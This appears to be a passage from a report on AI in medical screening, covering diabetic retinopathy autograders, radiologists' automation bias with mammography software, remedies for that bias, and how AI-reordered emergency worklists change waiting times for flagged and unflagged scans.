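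The evidence on the autograder's accuracy is mixed. The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), rates iGradingM as less sensitive than human graders at detecting any retinopathy. Much of what it misses may be harmless for now, because "any retinopathy" includes early changes that usually don't affect eyesight. Retinopathy also tends to progress slowly enough for the next screen to catch it. People who don't come back don't have that safeguard, and WHO reports that about 14% of those invited do not respond over two years.

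Fleming, Mellor and colleagues tested a possible replacement on images from 179,944 patients, taken between 2006 and 2016, in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland’s diabetic eye screening programme*. The new software would have removed 56.2% of screening visits from human grading. It detected 98.5% of the visits with disease serious enough for referral, missing 348 of 22,948, or about one for every 1,500 visits removed.

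These figures come from comparing the software's output with the programme's recorded grades. From 2012, iGradingM produced some of the "no disease" grades without a person viewing the images. If both programs missed the same damage, the test would have counted the new one as correct. Once people stop viewing some of a programme's images, its records become a less reliable test for the next filter. Fleming and colleagues also used a separate set of 744 images graded by experts, which avoids relying on those records but is far too small to measure rare misses.

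The rest of the UK still relies on human graders. The UK National Screening Committee does not currently recommend automated grading, according to its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (May 2026). The committee's evidence review found no randomised trial of a comparable system and no study of whether patients kept better eyesight. In the largest study reviewed, which covered 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, three of eight commercial systems matched human graders' sensitivity for disease that needs referral. The review nevertheless concluded that the evidence was strong enough to try the better systems in the live service.

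The English proposal addresses the problem with Scotland's small tests. England already has a second person grade a random 10% of the images that the first grader passed as normal, and the proposal would keep this check when software replaces the first grader. In Fleming and colleagues' data, a 10% sample of the removed visits would have contained about 35 of the 348 missed referral cases, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about a third. The review suggests checking a larger share at first.

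## How readers behave when a machine has sorted their cases

The number of cancers people find in low-scoring exams depends partly on how carefully they read them, and sorting can affect their reading in two ways. Readers may become quicker or slower to suspect cancer when their pile contains more or fewer cancers than usual, even if they see no score. A visible score or tag can also change a reader's mind about a particular exam. Both effects can occur at once in a working programme, but experiments can partly separate them because researchers choose the cases and can have the same people read them with and without the software.

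### When cancer becomes more common

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same effect in radiologists. During what they took to be ordinary screening, where 1% of cases had cancer, they missed cancers that radiologists found in a test set where half the cases had cancer.

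The usual explanation is that each reader has a threshold of suspicion and flags whatever exceeds it. When cancer is common, a flag is more likely to be right, so it makes sense to flag fainter signs. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) call this change in threshold a criterion shift. It should raise sensitivity and lower specificity when targets become common, and do the opposite when they become rare.

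Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested both effects of sorting on the same exams. They took 758 mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. A team of radiologists double-read the exams and held consensus discussions. At least six weeks later, the same team read the exams again with scores and marks from Lunit's commercial software. The table compares the team's decisions with those made in the original screening. The last column counts the software's flags instead of recalls, because the software does not recall patients on its own.

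| | Original screening | Enriched pile, no AI | Enriched pile, with AI | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| Cancers found (of 379) | 232 | 307 | 284 | 261 |
| False alarms (of 379) | 6 | 124 | 53 | 15 |

Nobody had told the radiologists how many exams contained cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and subconsciously lowered their thresholds, which would explain why they found 75 more cancers than the original readers and recalled 118 more healthy women.

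Something besides a lower threshold probably made healthy exams harder to recognise. In the simplest statistical model of detection, suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy exams and one for exams with cancer. Under that model, readers who changed only their threshold could have raised sensitivity to 81% while keeping specificity at about 94%, but specificity fell to 67%. The original readers were different people, and they knew about earlier biopsies and symptoms. The study's radiologists also lacked earlier mammograms for comparison. In the Norwegian review by Martiniussen and colleagues, earlier mammograms helped readers recognise harmless findings.

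Real triage also changes prevalence much less. Even among MASAI's top-scoring exams, only about one in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis. We should therefore expect a smaller shift in the same direction.

The low-scoring pile matters more for safety, because Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect its readers to become less suspicious. In MASAI, single readers found about one cancer in every 5,000 exams that scored 1 to 7. At 50 exams an hour, someone who read nothing else would find about one cancer every 100 hours. The experiments above went no lower than one target in a hundred, so we can't use them to judge how well people read when cancers are this rare.

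### What the software's verdict does to a reader

With the software's advice, the Stockholm radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women but found 23 fewer cancers. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. An earlier study had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The radiologists' results moved towards the software's in both healthy women recalled and cancers found.

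Individual readers withdrew 168 flags after seeing the AI information and added six. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168 cases. Since readers added so few flags, most of the 16 gains must have come from consensus discussions that reversed an earlier decision not to recall.

Readers mostly deferred to the AI when they were already unsure. Of the 168 exams on which they deferred, they had rated 161 a 3, the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion, and they rarely withdrew a flag from exams they had rated higher. As a result, detection fell more for smaller tumours. The team found 119 invasive cancers of up to 15 mm with AI and 134 without it. For larger cancers, it found 128 with AI and 134 without.

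Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions. In the first, the software moves the reader's threshold towards its own, so the reader misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms, or the reverse. A programme might want this, for example to make its radiologists more consistent. In the second, the reader copies the software's errors. Their experiment can't fully separate the two. The reading with AI also always came second, so some of the change may have come from practice or from ordinary inconsistency between readings.

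Other researchers have deliberately shown readers wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

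| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures reflect both the harm that bad advice does and the help that good advice gives, though people often attribute them to the harm alone. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones but didn't compare either with unaided reading, so it can't show how many of the 12 exams the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

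*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists may have been more cautious than they would be with good software, because frequent errors gave them more chances to notice that it was unreliable. The result is good evidence that experts can be swayed, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

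### Cancers that the software misses

The most important error in triage is a low score on an exam that contains cancer. Three experiments compared how often people found such cancers with and without the software.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the English screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 exams unaided and again six weeks later with Lunit's software. The exams included 14 cancers the software had missed. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used 90 chest X-rays and made-up AI results, which wrongly labelled four lung cancers "normal". They also describe an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which different people read with and without the software.

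| Experiment | Found without software | Found with software that missed the cancer | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 97% | 67% | 31% |
| Taib and colleagues | 71% | 39% | 45% |

The figures are imprecise. The chest X-ray result comes from five radiologists reading four cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of cancers they found with AI is about 53% to 79%. But the loss was large in all three experiments.

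PRAIM offers a rough comparison from routine screening. Radiologists in its AI group found cancer in exams tagged "normal" at a rate 45% lower than the control group's. Taib and colleagues measured a loss of the same size, but the match is partly luck, because PRAIM's figure rests on few cancers and has other possible explanations. Still, the experiments make it harder to dismiss the PRAIM difference as chance.

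A loss of this size would weaken the remaining human reader, the main safeguard in reduced reading. Suppose the software gives a low score to five of every 100 cancers that a single unaided radiologist would find. If nobody reads those exams, the programme misses all five. If one radiologist reads them but misses 45% of the cancers because of the low score, the programme misses about two. The reader clearly still helps, but a calculation that assumes unaided performance would overstate how much.

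The same calculation explains how software can mislead readers about individual cancers and still help them overall. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the English test set, far more than it would miss in an ordinary sample. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 radiologists on 150 exams, half with cancer, that were not chosen to include extra software errors. With AI support, the radiologists' average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, though chance could explain that increase (p = 0.06).

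Both teams tracked the readers' eyes. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without, and they spent longer on the cancers with AI. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true if the software has marked the right place. When the software had missed the cancer, the English readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. This 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Many readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it.

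### Does experience protect readers?

Two recent experiments found that experienced readers resisted wrong advice. In one of them, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. In ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm. Without AI, the three novices were certain there was no aneurysm at those spots in 19 of 30 readings, but with AI they were certain in only seven. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

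In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a right or wrong estimate of cancer risk. Early trainees chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

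The kind of error may explain why even experienced screening readers in England missed so many cancers. In the aneurysm study, the software pointed to a particular vessel, and an expert could look at it and recognise a harmless shape. The trainees' written cases described the findings, so the trainees had them whatever the software estimated. The advanced trainees evidently saw that the estimates were wrong, since their median confidence in them was 1 out of 5. When software leaves a cancer unmarked on a mammogram, an expert who doubts the result has no particular spot to check and has to search the whole image again.

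This explanation fits the available studies, but none tested it directly. The aneurysm study did not include scans in which the software had missed an aneurysm. Its readers worried little about such misses because many assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything. Assigning experienced radiologists to the low-scoring pile in reduced reading may therefore help less than the false-alarm experiments suggest.

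### Flags that radiologists set aside

Radiologists can also trust software too little. ScreenTrustCAD, a paired trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, used Lunit software as a third independent reader of exams from 54,991 women in 2021 and 2022. An exam went to consensus discussion if either radiologist or the software flagged it.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what happened to exams flagged by different combinations of readers. The last column below is the product of the two published percentages.

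| Who flagged the exam | Recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not the software | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the software | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The first two rows make a fair comparison because in each case one reader disagreed with the other two. The panel recalled women flagged only by a radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the software. Yet the software's lone flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses per flagged exam. In the next two rows, panels also recalled women more often when a second radiologist agreed with the first than when the software did, although recalls supported by the software were ten times as likely to find cancer.

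Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, attributes the gap to a lack of trust in the software. The numbers are consistent with that, but they don't prove that panels should have recalled more of the women whom only the software had flagged. The 22% applies only to the exams that the panels found most convincing, and the rest may have contained far fewer cancers. If panels had recalled women flagged only by the software as often as those flagged only by one radiologist, they would have recalled another 96 women per 1,000 flagged exams. Those additional recalls would have needed to find about three cancers to match the detection rate of recalls based on one radiologist's flag.

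Interval cancers could show whether the panels dismissed real cancers. AuntMinnie reports that the investigators planned to count them once enough time had passed. Some of the software's advantage came from in situ cancers, where overdiagnosis is a concern. For invasive cancer alone, the gap was smaller but still about fourfold. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of recalls flagged only by the software found invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% of those flagged by only one radiologist.

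The hospital replaced one of its two readers with the software in mid-2023. Imaging Technology News (2024) published the company's comparison of nine months before the pandemic with nine months after the change, in which the recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. Other changes may have contributed, since the periods are more than four years apart, but panels evidently did not start recalling everyone the software flagged.

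### Too much trust and too little

The experiments mostly found excessive trust in the software, while ScreenTrustCAD found signs of too little. These results conflict less than they seem to. The Stockholm readers in the 2024 experiment withdrew 168 flags and added six, and the trial's panels set aside more than 95% of the exams that only the software had flagged. In both studies, radiologists accepted the software's normal results more readily than its flags. Favoring normal results is sensible when cancer is so rare, but it wastes some of the software's ability to find cancers that people overlook.

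The English experiment also fits this pattern. On 14 healthy exams that the software had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they could see the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an image that the software had marked in three places. Six of ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did with AI. The software's highest score on the image was 35 out of 100, which readers may have taken as a sign that the finding was unimportant.

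By contrast, readers in some other studies flagged more cases with AI. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong "abnormal" labels raised the false-alarm rate from 51% to as much as 86%. The radiologists had good reason to be cautious, because they believed that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75 and a follow-up scan in an experiment has no consequences. Novices in the aneurysm study also accepted the AI's false alarms. In routine screening, AITIC's radiologists recalled more women with AI than without.

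It is also unclear how much it matters that the advice comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either AI or a human expert, and lost a similar amount of accuracy in both cases. ScreenTrustCAD's panels, however, treated radiologists and software very differently. One possible reason is that the panels were radiologists judging their colleagues' opinions, with the images in front of them, and deciding whether to recall a real woman.

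How a programme presents a flag probably also matters. When PRAIM's safety net prompted radiologists to look again at a marked area, they accepted 48% of the alerts, and 24% of the alerts led to a recall. That recall rate was about five times the rate for exams flagged only by software in ScreenTrustCAD. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the systems used different thresholds and the other reader in PRAIM may already have flagged the exam. But they suggest that a programme can influence how much radiologists trust software.

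### Ways to reduce the bias

The most common proposal is to show the software's output only after the reader has made a first judgement. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest way to protect readers from anchoring on someone else's answer. This order ensures that the reader has searched the image unaided. It also leaves a record of that first judgement, so a programme can later count how often the software changed a correct decision to a wrong one.

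Asking readers for a first judgement before showing them the AI's advice does not stop them from changing their minds. In a Milan experiment described by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 exams, and researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases, measured when readers saw the AI's advice before deciding. Anchoring bias, measured through readers' revisions, occurred in 33.9%. If the two measures are comparable, asking for a first judgement made little difference.

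In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some trainees said they changed their ratings after seeing AI output because it drew their attention to something they had overlooked. Others said they trusted it more than their own judgement. Showing AI output only after readers have made their own rating therefore keeps the benefit of a second look, but also some of the bias towards the AI's answer.

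A stricter version hides the software's output from radiologists during their individual reads. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read without the software, which could only add exams to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists saw its results. The first part of Norway's AIMS trial also withholds the results until consensus. This keeps the results from biasing individual readers, but also from helping them find cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers and her colleagues are now comparing AI support shown immediately with support shown on request.

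Researchers have tested several other remedies:

| Remedy | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the suspicious area on a chest X-ray | When AI wrongly said "normal", misses fell from 33% to 21% | The session with outlines always came last |
| Tell radiologists that the AI result will not stay on file | False alarms fell from 86% to 80.5%, and misses from 33% to 27%, which could be chance | No real legal consequences |
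| Add a heatmap of what influenced the software | Both biases in Milan fell by about half, to 17% | Six readers, with heatmaps in the last session |
| Train doctors in the use of AI | Trained doctors still reasoned less accurately after wrong advice | No untrained group for comparison |
| Insert extra images known to contain cancer | Sensitivity no better than with double screening | No test of a pile with one reader |

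The first two results come from Bernstein and colleagues. The outline appeared only on images that the software called abnormal, yet when outlines were used, readers missed fewer cancers in the images without one. The researchers suggest that outlines saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the other images. Keeping results on file probably had its effect because readers feared being blamed for overruling the software. Two of the aneurysm readers described the same pressure, saying they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it.

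Heatmaps may help less in practice than they did in Milan. They show where the software reacted but not why, and Pesapane warns that they can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The training result comes from a randomised trial that Sánchez describes. In it, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course worked on written cases with a chatbot's suggestions.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted images of cancers against double screening. The inserted images make targets more common, which should keep readers alert. Double screening is a demanding comparison, though, and a programme that has already dropped the second reader for low-scoring exams would need to know whether the inserted images improve on ordinary single reading.

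Changing the software's threshold is another option. Taib and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds with human behaviour in mind, since readers seem better at dismissing a false mark than at noticing a missing one. Their readers also took longer on exams with more marks, spending 25 seconds on exams with none and 34 seconds on exams with four or more, according to AuntMinnie.

None of these remedies works when readers can infer the score from the routing. A radiologist reading a list of single-reader exams knows that the software rated them low risk, even if the screen shows no number. To prevent this, a programme could give the first reader a mixed list, hide the scores, and send the high-scoring exams to a second reader afterwards. The first reader would then see cancer at the usual rate and could not tell which exams nobody else would check.

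## Reordered worklists in emergency radiology

Hospitals reorder worklists mainly for emergencies such as intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. Half of the deaths from it occur within 24 hours, according to *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*. Radiologists look for the blood on a CT scan, which uses X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the head.

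### How a queue divides the waiting

Suppose an average of 10 scans arrive each hour and one radiologist can read an average of 12, with random arrivals and reading times. The radiologist is busy five-sixths of the time. Scans still queue because several sometimes arrive close together, and the mean wait before a reading starts is 25 minutes.

Suppose that software flags 10% of the scans. The radiologist finishes the current scan, then reads flagged scans before any others. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), by Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA, which regulates this software, applies the standard formula for such a queue. The formula adds up everything a new scan has to wait for.

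A new scan may have to wait for the radiologist to finish the current one. The radiologist has a five-in-six chance of being busy, and in the usual model of random reading times, the current reading then lasts another five minutes on average. This adds an average of R = 5/6 × 5 = 4.17 minutes to each new scan's wait.

A flagged scan also waits for the flagged scans already in the queue. Flagged scans take up a = 1/12 of the radiologist's time, so if their mean wait is W₁, the flagged scans ahead add an average of aW₁ minutes. Solving W₁ = R + aW₁ gives W₁ = R/(1 − a), or 4.5 minutes.

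Before reading an unflagged scan, the radiologist must finish the current scan, everything already in the queue, and any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime. If the radiologist is busy for a share b = 5/6 of the time, the mean wait for an unflagged scan is W₂ = R/((1 − a)(1 − b)), or 27.3 minutes. Since 1 − b is one-sixth, unflagged scans in this department wait six times as long on average as flagged ones, whatever share the software flags.

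The average wait across all scans stays at 25 minutes. If the software flags a share p of the scans, then a = pb, and the average pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂ simplifies to R/(1 − b), which does not depend on p. The radiologist works at the same rate in either order, so the total waiting time saved on flagged scans is added to the others.

The table gives mean waits in minutes for the same radiologist under different conditions.

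| Scans arriving per hour | Share flagged | Every scan, without triage | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 5 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 25 | 4.5 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 25 | 6.3 | 37.5 |
| 11.5 | 10% | 115 | 5.3 | 127.2 |

A flag saves about two minutes in a quiet department, because few scans are waiting, and almost two hours in a department near full capacity. Using more elaborate models, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) also found in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* that triage helps most in busy, short-staffed departments.

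The radiologist could also interrupt the current scan whenever a flagged one arrives. In the 10% example, flagged scans would then wait about half a minute and unflagged scans 27.7 minutes, including time spent interrupted.

Reordering scans leaves the average wait unchanged only if flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read. The American College of Radiology's *Prioritization of Exams* warns that negative scans are often very quick to read, and that a radiologist may spend hours on positive ones while patients who could go home wait for a result. If flagged scans took 10 minutes each and the others about 4.4, keeping the overall mean at five, reading the flagged 10% first would raise the average wait from 28 to 31 minutes.

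### Where a missed bleed ends up

If the software flags 10% of scans, a bleed it misses waits with the unflagged scans for 27.3 minutes on average instead of 25. That added delay is small compared with the 20 minutes that flagging a bleed saves. If the software catches 87% of bleeds, the mean wait for all bleeds falls to about 7.5 minutes.

When the software flags 40% of scans, a bleed it misses waits 12.5 minutes longer than it would have without triage. If a hospital lowers the threshold to catch more bleeds, the remaining missed bleeds wait even longer because more harmless scans go ahead of them. The bleeds that the software catches also wait longer, since they share the priority queue with more false alarms.

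Patients also join the slower group if no software looks for their condition. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a department with programs to detect a blocked large artery in the brain and subdural haemorrhage (bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering), but not subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid around the brain). The simulated programs had the average accuracy of products cleared by the FDA. Patients with either of the first two conditions waited less, but those with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer.

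In a department that is busy 80% of the time and spends 30 minutes on each scan, the two programs would flag about 23% of scans. By the formula above, an unflagged scan would then wait about 147 minutes, compared with 120 without triage. In the simulation, lowering the subdural program's threshold eventually helped the subarachnoid patients, but only because the program began flagging their scans by mistake.

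### Pop-ups, marks and reordered lists

*Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways that a Texas hospital tried telling radiologists, between 2017 and 2019, that software had detected a possible bleed. The hospital first used a pop-up on a secondary monitor, then a mark beside the exam in the worklist, and finally a mark that also moved the exam up the list. Neither the pop-up nor the mark without reordering affected waiting times.

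Reordering did reduce waiting time, from about 15.75 to 12.01 minutes according to Stempniak's *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists’ CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times*. The study's abstract, reproduced in a library record for Bhalla and O'Connor's commentary, *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (2021), instead compares exams while reordering was in use, when unflagged exams waited 15.45 minutes and flagged ones 12.02.

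That gap overstates the time a patient with a bleed gained, because reordering also delays the unflagged exams. In the queue above with 40% of scans flagged, the gap is 31 minutes, but a flagged scan waits only 19 minutes less than it would have without reordering. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, reordering probably saved the average flagged patient somewhat less than the 3.4 minutes between the two figures.

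The same hospital later tested reordering for blood clots in the lungs. AuntMinnie's *AI-assisted tool cuts CTPA report turnaround, exam wait times* (2023) reports that reordering cut the wait for scans with clots by about 12 minutes.

Other hospitals relied on alerts. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) studied 4,450 emergency patients, 3,017 of them scanned after their university hospital installed software from Aidoc. The software showed an alert on the radiologist's workstation but did not reorder the worklist. Radiologists took 63 minutes on average to tell the emergency department about a bleed, compared with 70 before the installation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Report times did not improve, which Seyam and colleagues attribute to the unchanged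 worklist.

The software found 87.2% of bleeds overall, but its sensitivity varied widely by type.

| Type of bleed | Found by the software | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| More than one type | 139 of 141 | 98.6% |
| Within the brain's fluid-filled chambers | 34 of 35 | 97.1% |
| Subarachnoid | 36 of 45 | 80.0% |
| Subdural | 74 of 107 | 69.2% |
| Chronic subdural only | 9 of 27 | 33.3% |

The published rates work out to about 55 missed bleeds, 33 of them subdural. Seyam and colleagues consider the misses among chronic subdural bleeds acceptable for reordering, because most of these patients can wait. Readers cannot tell from an overall sensitivity figure which patients the software would move down the worklist, or how much a delay would hurt them.

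*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage et al., 2024) also tested an Aidoc pop-up, at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The study compared 3,716 scans read without the software to 6,238 read with it a few months later. Reports on scans with bleeds took 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it. Radiologists' sensitivity was already 98.6% without the software, which left little room for improvement, and was 98.9% with it. Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, equivalent to about 24 more false alarms among the 4,870 scans without a bleed in the second period.

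Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that Savage and colleagues partly blamed the pop-up, which appeared outside the worklist. Jerome Avondo, of Aidoc, replied that doctors often pass on urgent results by word of mouth before anyone finalises a report, so report times don't reflect the benefit. This criticism of the measure is fair, and Seyam's hospital also phoned in its results before finalising reports. But when Seyam and colleagues timed those calls, they found only the uncertain seven-minute gain.

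A hospital in Seoul added the software's scores to the worklist and let its two radiologists choose the reading order. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* (2025) compares 541 scans from the 35 days before the change with 415 from the 35 days after. The typical bleed moved from about seventh in the day's reading order to first or second. The radiologists read 76% of bleeds in the first quarter of the day's list, up from 49%. The radiologists did not know that a study was under way, so that knowledge could not have affected their reading habits.

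The study also reports that average report time fell from 1,452 to 870 minutes for scans with bleeds and from 2,084 to 1,184 minutes for scans without them. Reordering alone can't make both groups faster, so something else must have changed, perhaps the workload. The earlier averages are also inconsistent, because with bleeds in 13% of scans they imply an overall average of about 2,000 minutes, but the paper gives 1,610. The change in reading order is better evidence, because a general speed-up would not move bleeds ahead of other scans.

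### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the software presents a flag. A pop-up helps only if the radiologist notices it, leaves the current task and finds the exam in the list, whereas reordering makes the flagged exam the next one to open.

The benefit of flagging also depends on the length of the queue. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compares how long flagged and unflagged scans waited before a radiologist first opened them. Flagging made no significant difference for emergency patients, but flagged outpatient scans were opened about 604 minutes sooner. Emergency doctors had already asked for a fast reading, so the software could do little to speed it up. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found the largest gain in exams that doctors had ordered as routine.

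*Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) reports the most dramatic result. One department's software changed the label of a routine head scan to "stat", meaning urgent, if it detected a bleed. Over three months, the median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for upgraded scans and 512 minutes for those that stayed routine. This again compares flagged scans with unflagged ones, but the gap is so large that most of it must be a real gain. A specialist reviewed the software's 34 apparent false alarms and found four probable bleeds that the original readers had missed.

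| Study | How radiologists learned of a flag | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| O’Neill and colleagues, first two phases | Pop-up, then a mark in the list | No effect on waiting time |
| O’Neill and colleagues, third phase | Reordered list | 12 minutes' wait if flagged, about 15 if not |
| Seyam and colleagues | Pop-up | Bleeds communicated after 63 minutes, 70 before |
| Savage and colleagues | Pop-up | Bleeds reported after 150 minutes, 147 before |
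| *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software* | Scores in the list | Bleeds read first or second, about seventh before |
| Arbabshirani and colleagues | Routine scans upgraded to urgent | 19 minutes if upgraded, 512 if not |

None of these studies randomly assigned patients, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. The clearest example is work by Davis and colleagues, which *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, a review, cites in favour of reordering. Report time fell by eight minutes, from 67 to 59, but length of stay fell by 46 minutes, from 471 to 425. An earlier report could save more than eight minutes by sparing some patients a long wait for the next step, but a gain almost six times as large suggests that something else also improved.

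### The longest waits

The average wait can fall while a few patients wait dangerously long, probably including those whose condition the software missed. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* by simulating a Hamburg hospital. They used its actual rates of imaging and reporting to simulate about a million chest X-rays over 11,000 days. The software looked for eight findings and ranked them by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top.

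They compared the usual order of arrival with several ways of reordering. One threshold kept false alarms at 5% for each finding but missed 18% of the collapsed lungs. Another missed only 5% but raised more false alarms. A third version used the first threshold but moved any X-ray to the front once it reached a maximum waiting time. The table gives the time in minutes until the radiologist completed the report.

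| Reading order | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| Reordered, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| Reordered, few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| Reordered, few false alarms, with a cap | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Reordered by perfect software | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

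Reordering the worklist more than halved the average wait for X-rays showing a collapsed lung, but the longest wait rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. Cutting the miss rate to 5% didn't shorten the longest wait. At the hospital's rate of disease, a million X-rays include about 38,000 collapsed lungs, so the software would still miss about 1,900, and the missed cases that waited longest would be behind more false alarms.

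The cap on waiting time added about three minutes on average and removed most of the increase in the longest wait. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that it keeps the longest wait as short as reading in order of arrival does. This is roughly true for collapsed lungs, where the longest wait was 979 minutes with the cap and 890 in order of arrival. But for congestion, the second most urgent finding, it was 1,357 minutes with the cap and 916 in order of arrival. A cap shortens the longest waits only if the radiologist has time to read the overdue scans, which compete for that time with one another and with the flagged scans.

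These delays are simulated, and measurements of real ones are hard to find. As of late 2025, Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had quantified the delay to patients whom triage moves back. The Seoul software missed two bleeds, which the radiologists found, but the study does not report how long those patients waited. To measure such delays, a hospital would have to record when each scan arrived and when someone opened it, then identify every urgent case the software had failed to flag. Mastrianni and colleagues say it is technically difficult to collect such data for a list with many conditions.

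### A randomised trial of chest X-rays

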